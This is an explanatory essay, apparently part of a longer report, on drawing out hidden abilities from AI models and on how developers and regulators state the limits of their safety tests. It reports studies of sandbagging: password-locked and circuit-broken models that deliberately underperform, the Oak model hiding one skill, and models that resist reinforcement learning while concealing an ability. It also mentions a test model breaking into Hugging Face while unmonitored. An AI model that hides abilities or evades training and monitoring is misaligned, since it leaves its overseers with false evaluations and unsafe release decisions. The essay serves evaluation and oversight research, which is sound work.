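Where nobody can supply good examples, developers can use reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, but the grader has to recognise good work. If a grader gives a competent laboratory plan the same mark as a brilliant one, training does not push the model towards the brilliant one. A capture-the-flag exercise avoids this problem because a program can check the flag. People can also spend a week judging something an agent produced in five minutes, so Redwood Research thinks weak grading may become a serious problem only when models are far better than humans.

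Training with a good signal may still leave some underperformance. Suppose a model holds back on one task in a thousand, which may be the dangerous one. Correcting this would raise its average score by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so training puts little pressure on the model to change. Training on short tasks may also fail to draw out skills that a model picks up while working on something for weeks.

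### Password-locked models

To test whether training removes underperformance, researchers need models with a hidden ability that they can verify. Greenblatt and colleagues built some in 2024. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding experiments, a model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

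In coding and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, did better than it did but often stayed far below their own performance with the password, however many answers they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

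The locked models also did not fully recover their ability to explain mistakes in code, even with good demonstrations. They had originally learned this skill through reinforcement learning, which produced better results than imitating the demonstrations could. This fits Redwood Research's concern that a model's best method may not be the one shown in its examples.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining mistakes when there were no good demonstrations but answers could be graded reliably. One version generated 32,000 answers in 50 rounds and trained on the best tenth of each round. The method depended on the locked model sometimes succeeding. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that training produced few correct answers to reward, and reinforcement learning recovered less of the ability. It recovered nothing from a model that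 produced random text.

### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for eliciting hidden abilities from models. It used ordinary password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, whose training disrupts their internal activity on the task when the password is missing. The methods included worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective.

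A later experiment on the same two kinds of model gave a less clear result. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried six main methods, including their own, on versions of a Mistral model with and without instruction training. Their method finds the attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) whose links with other heads weaken most when the model underperforms. It then trains small adjustments to those heads only. The table shows the accuracy each method reached without the password.

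| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
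| Training selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

No method was best for all four models. An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning all the weights would have reported 28% for a model that reached 58% with five worked examples. The same examples recovered less than half as much from the circuit-broken version.

Fine-tuning may have done badly here partly because it had too little data. In related tests, Niyigaba and colleagues used as few as 4 or 16 demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs of full fine-tuning on the locked base model. An evaluator who fine-tuned the model only once could easily have been misled.

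### An ability hidden on one task

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran an experiment that closely resembles the problem with the ten tasks. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a blue team had to identify which ones did. One of the two, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many tasks unless it received a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks.

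The blue team used prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activity to classify the five models, and got one right. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they were copies of a real weaker model's mistakes, so a natural-looking pattern of scores was not evidence that a model had shown its full ability.

In a second phase, Taylor and colleagues let the blue team train the models. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored Cedar's performance on that task. The team identified Cedar this way but ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hidden skill. Later analysis showed it would have worked on Oak too.

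Training on a different task improved Cedar's capture-the-flag score but not Oak's. Training Cedar on one demonstration of a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 percentage points. Training Oak on a reasoning task raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its capture-the-flag score. A developer with no capture-the-flag demonstrations would have seen no sign that Oak could do better. The ten-task evaluation fails in the same way when the one hidden ability falls in the test half.

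Training against refusals did not recover hidden ability in either model. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most other tasks also fell. Earlier studies had found that this kind of training could work, though they often used data much closer to the test. A helpful-only model that never refuses may therefore still not show its full ability.

Fine-tuning could also overshoot. Oak gained about 35 points from one capture-the-flag demonstration, although its password added only 13. Some models that were not sandbagging gained 10 points on other tests. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. These gains make it hard to tell which models were sandbagging, but an evaluator who wants an upper limit does not need to know, because a score that is somewhat too high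 after training is still a cautious bound.

### How far do artificial locks resemble natural cases?

In all these experiments, researchers designed the model to underperform. A password gives the model a simple rule for when to do so, whereas a natural cause might depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers had also often trained the strong model specifically for the task, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern on very small models. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later through fine-tuning, but the amounts were still small.

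Not all of these differences make natural cases harder. Cedar and Oak learned their rule directly, whereas a model that decides for itself when to hold back may have to reason about it, and that reasoning could reveal what it is doing. But such a model might also adapt to the evaluator's methods, which a fixed lock cannot do.

An elicitation method can succeed on one model for a reason that would not apply to another. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* describes training that restored the performance of models whose prompts told them to underperform. The training worked by making the models worse at following those prompts in general, so it might do nothing for a model that underperforms for another reason.

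Natural examples are scarce. Greenblatt and colleagues mention models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, 2025) describes a somewhat more natural case than a password. Mistral Large underperformed in one setting without being instructed to, and adding random noise to its weights recovered its full performance. But noise recovered almost nothing from the circuit-broken models in the table. Taylor and colleagues also tried noise on Cedar and Oak after the blue team's exercise ended. It raised scores by about 9% on average where the two models were hiding an ability and by 4% where they were not, but the difference was not consistent enough to rely on.

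Redwood Research thinks that a few successful tests of training on very different kinds of underperformance would be substantial evidence that it works on other kinds too. It reasons that if a training signal penalises underperformance, training should remove it whatever the cause. *The Elicitation Game* provides evidence against this, at least when data is limited, because the best method for its models changed with the type of lock. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to resist reinforcement learning could undergo it and still hide an ability, while performing well on related tasks.

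Tests of this kind cannot check for abilities the researchers don't already know about. They can tell that Cedar has recovered because they can use the password to see its full score. A new model has no password, so a developer who raises its score from 20% to 35% cannot tell whether it could score higher.

The developer of Tern can still replace "assumed to be its best" with evidence that readers can examine. Suppose it fine-tunes Tern on expert solutions to separate problems of each kind, and the best score rises from 18% to 21%. With the same margin of 10 points, the limit becomes 31%. The developer should publish the number and quality of the solutions and the other methods it tried, and state the remaining assumption that Tern did not hide an ability throughout the training.

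## Do developers and regulators state the scope of their results?

The fictional developer of Tern 1.0 states whom its result covers, how many tokens they can use and when the result expires. Real developers usually describe their approach in a safety framework, which sets out how the company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

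### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tries to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get an AI model to do. Its testers therefore use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also account for fine-tuning, as they did for gpt-oss.

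A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union.

| Entry | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
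| Attacker in biology | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | The same |
| Attacker in cybersecurity | None named at the High threshold | Small organisations, at the middle of three tiers |
| Fine-tuning by attackers | Tested if the company will release the weights | No mention |
| Safety margin | An allowance for uncertainty, with no figure | "Appropriate" margins, with no figure |
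| Re-testing | As needed | As needed, plus a check every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models |

In these thresholds, OpenAI gives no figure for the attacker's money, time or number of attempts. A novice could be a student with $500 or a member of a group with $5 million, and a test designed for the student might provide little evidence about what the group could do.

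The biology threshold is clearer about what counts as help. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, OpenAI cannot call a new model harmless just because a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. It may still relax its safeguards in response to such a release, but it must acknowledge this publicly, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

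The two documents define severe harm very differently, but the newer one's middle biology tier has the same wording as the older one's High threshold. Both concern help for novices. A model in the lowest tier may still lower barriers for experts, so a result below the middle tier does not rule out an expert using the model to kill 50 people.

### A lower bound, and a decision that needs an upper one

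OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. Scaffolds and other techniques keep improving, so the company watches for new ones and reassesses its evaluations as needed. It repeated this position in the 2026 document.

This matches the inequality C(M, T) ≤ C(M, A), but a decision to release a model without extra safeguards needs an upper limit. Every model covered by the Preparedness Framework first goes through automated tests with warning levels that OpenAI chose in advance. If the scores stay below those levels, a group of company leaders may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

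OpenAI can treat the score as a lower bound and still use this procedure if its warning levels leave enough room for better attacks. If the danger threshold were 40%, a warning level of 25% might be cautious, but one of 39% would not be. OpenAI writes that it takes the uncertainty into account but does not state how much room it leaves, so outsiders cannot tell whether its levels are cautious.

OpenAI's plan for handling sandbagging has a similar gap. The company would either find a method that overcomes the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would score without sandbagging. The second option is hard to apply because nobody knows how much higher that score would be.

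The framework also assumes that if a model has not crossed the High threshold, versions that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling it (training another model to imitate it) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless the company has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for a model that scored far below the threshold, but if a model scored just below it, a small gain from fine-tuning could be enough to cross it.

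Google DeepMind has acknowledged that there is no clear limit on how much elicitation to do. For misuse, testers can use the threat model to set one, stopping once they have clearly exceeded what the attacker could manage. They can't set a limit this way for a model that might act on its own, because there is no attacker to compare against.

### Astra and the cost of guessing low

OpenAI has one definite rule for uncertain cases. In the governance framework, it reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. In practice, this is an unquantified safety margin.

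The company applied the rule to Astra in August 2026. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which is above High, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have treated Astra as an ordinary model for another 25 days.

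That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI had in effect made a less cautious judgment, relying on an inability argument to leave out a safeguard. It has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computation.

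In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on August 18, eleven days after the first announcement about Astra. Like a test result, a framework can become outdated when models advance beyond the assumptions behind it.

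### Promises that outsiders can check

Other companies' frameworks also lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

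The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could write much better frameworks without inventing new practices.

Two legal systems now refer to these frameworks. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. For misuse, the Code expects evaluators to match the elicitation that malicious actors could realistically carry out. The evaluator therefore stands in for an attacker, and the developer has to defend its view of what attackers could realistically do.

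A California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI's reviewers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

This arrangement could discourage precise commitments. If a company promises a margin of 10 percentage points and uses 8, it has clearly broken its promise. If it had promised only an "appropriate" margin, a regulator would have to prove that 8 points was inappropriate. Regulators could correct this by specifying what every framework must contain, including an attacker budget and a numerical margin.

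A company's framework describes its general approach, so the numbers for a particular model have to come from that model's report. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major releases, but may redact or summarise it to protect safety or intellectual property.

### How often do published results give the settings?

The largest survey of reporting habits covers academic papers. *Frontier Lag* searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers, most from January 2022 to April 2026, that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. The researchers obtained the full text of 4,766 and used an AI model to extract what each paper disclosed about its tests.

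Of the 3,052 papers for which they could work out which settings applied, 36 disclosed all of them, or 1.2%. The proportion varied widely by setting:

| What the paper should disclose | Share of full texts that did |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

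The figures for reasoning and tools include only papers on models that had these features. Full disclosure rose slowly, from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

Several small omissions can add up to a large error. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of nine settings that each reduce a model's performance to 90% of what it would otherwise be, which together would leave 39% (0.9^9 ≈ 0.39). The settings are not independent, since a good scaffold may make up for a poor prompt, but a reader who knows none of them cannot estimate the loss.

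Out-of-date models are another source of error. The typical paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 30% more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet trails Claude Opus 4.5. This estimate depends on guessed test dates for most papers. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known capability score, the gap was only about a third as large.

The researchers found that papers with negative conclusions used models no more outdated than those in papers with positive conclusions.

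The survey did not cover dangerous-capability evaluations, so none of this is direct evidence about them. Testers who work with AI developers may keep better records than medical researchers trying out a chatbot. Even so, McFadyen and colleagues reviewed accounts that included reports by developers, and most of the accounts gave no token limit. An account without a token limit cannot support a bound for any particular attacker, however carefully the testers worked.

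### What outside reviewers concluded about Anthropic

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues for a conclusion about its models as a group. METR (2026) reviewed one argument from the February 2026 report, about the risk that "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model" would automate AI research. That wording makes the scope clear, and the argument stops covering all of Anthropic's models once the company has a more capable one. METR's review was also provisional, since METR promised another update if changes to the public report materially affected its opinions.

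Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, covered the period up to July 15. It considered three threats: misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the first threat from "very low" to "low".

METR reviewed that rating in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

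The word "low" therefore doesn't show that the rating rests on an inability argument. Such a rating gets weaker with each new model, even if nothing else at the company changes, whereas one based on good safeguards might still hold for a stronger model if the safeguards still worked. A rating based on inability also depends on full elicitation, which Barnett and Thiergart find hardest to justify for models that might act on their own.

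### When does a result expire?

A new scaffold can make Tern's claim false if someone within the declared scope uses it to exceed the 28% limit. Wider access, through a weight leak or a new fine-tuning service, leaves the claim true of the people it covered but creates a new group of attackers it does not cover.

Cheaper compute raises scores more gradually, so a developer can use it to choose an expiry date. Suppose the price of tokens halves every four months, and each doubling of the token budget adds 4 points to Tern's best score. With the same margin, the limit for a person with $1,000 would rise from 28% to 32% after four months, 36% after eight, and 40%, the danger threshold, after a year. An expiry date of six months leaves some room for a better scaffold, but a date two years away would be far too late, because the limit would reach the threshold a year earlier.

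OpenAI's governance framework includes a version of this entry. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it records a justification, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For models under the EU's AI Act, it will update the model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk.

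The company also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The first of these exceptions could let OpenAI skip an update when the old result no longer holds, if it judged "capabilities" by the weights alone. An outsider can publish a scaffold that changes what people achieve with a model without changing its weights. OpenAI's examples of reasons to update are further training, new uses or integrations, and serious incidents. A better scaffold could qualify under the general rule, but naming it explicitly would be safer.

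Re-testing helps only if the developer can act on the result. If a new test raised Tern's limit to 41%, the developer could cut the token allowance, add safeguards or withdraw the model that day. Any of these could prevent further harm, though not undo harm done since the last test.

If a developer had released Tern's weights, it could not change the released copies after getting the same bad news, so its original claim would have to hold for as long as people used the model. In the price example, if the trend continued, the price would halve 15 times in five years and add 60 points to the limit, which is more than any plausible margin could cover. OpenAI's practice of fine-tuning a model before an open release accounts for attackers' wider access but not for the extra years they have to use it.

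### Should development stop if the assumptions are unjustified?

*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that regulators require more than disclosure. Outside experts would review a developer's published assumptions and its reasons for them. Regulators could then forbid further development, and certain deployments, if the evaluations revealed too high a chance of danger, if the developer listed no assumptions, or if its justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with "very high probability".

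This standard is demanding even for an existing model. Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95% confident that the threat modelling, proxy tasks and elicitation were all adequate. If it were equally confident in each, given that the previous ones were adequate, that confidence would have to be about 98% (0.983^3 ≈ 0.95).

The standard is even harder to meet for models that do not exist yet. Developers try to anticipate dangerous abilities in these models by testing for precursor abilities, which should appear first. This requires further assumptions, including that the dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursor and that the gap between them is wide enough to notice. If the precursor appears after 100 units of training compute and the dangerous ability after 150, a developer that tests at 90 units and again at 180 will find neither the first time and both the second. Barnett and Thiergart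 see no method for predicting the size of this gap, or even whether it exists.

They also concede that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions well. Critics can therefore object that the proposal amounts to an immediate halt, whatever the evaluations find. A supporter could accept this and reply that developers have no right to expect permission to build a system they cannot show is safe. How convincing this reply is depends on how dangerous one thinks the next models are, and the evaluations were supposed to help settle that question.

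As an intermediate option, a regulator could require a developer that cannot justify its assumptions to treat the model as capable and rely on safeguards. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. The argument that the model is incapable fails, but the developer may still have another argument for safety. The regulator would have to examine that argument just as closely, since safeguards also rest on assumptions.

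This option works only if adequate safeguards exist, which makes part of the original proposal persuasive. OpenAI's own framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, and Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. So the company already accepts the principle of a conditional halt, but it disagrees with Barnett and Thiergart about who should decide and how much doubt should be enough to justify one.

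Safeguards also help little once a developer has published a model's weights, because attackers can remove the safeguards. If the model might be dangerous and the inability argument is unjustified, the developer has almost nothing else to rely on for an open release. A rule against such releases is easier to defend than a rule against all development, since the developer could still study the model on its own servers.

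The other objection is that a detailed account of a test can help attackers. Barnett and Thiergart would not require a developer to publish anything that alerted malicious actors to a new threat. The risk varies by entry. An attacker learns little from the number of tokens in a test or the size of the margin, but a description of the most effective elicitation method could be directly useful, and a list of exclusions may reveal what nobody has tested.

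A developer could publish the harmless entries and show the rest to reviewers in confidence. Confidential material can change a reviewer's assessment. In METR's October review, for example, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Confidential review works only if the reviewers are independent and can report bad news. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models from inside. The pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors with the same access could also check whether a developer's elicitation matched the attacker in its threat model.
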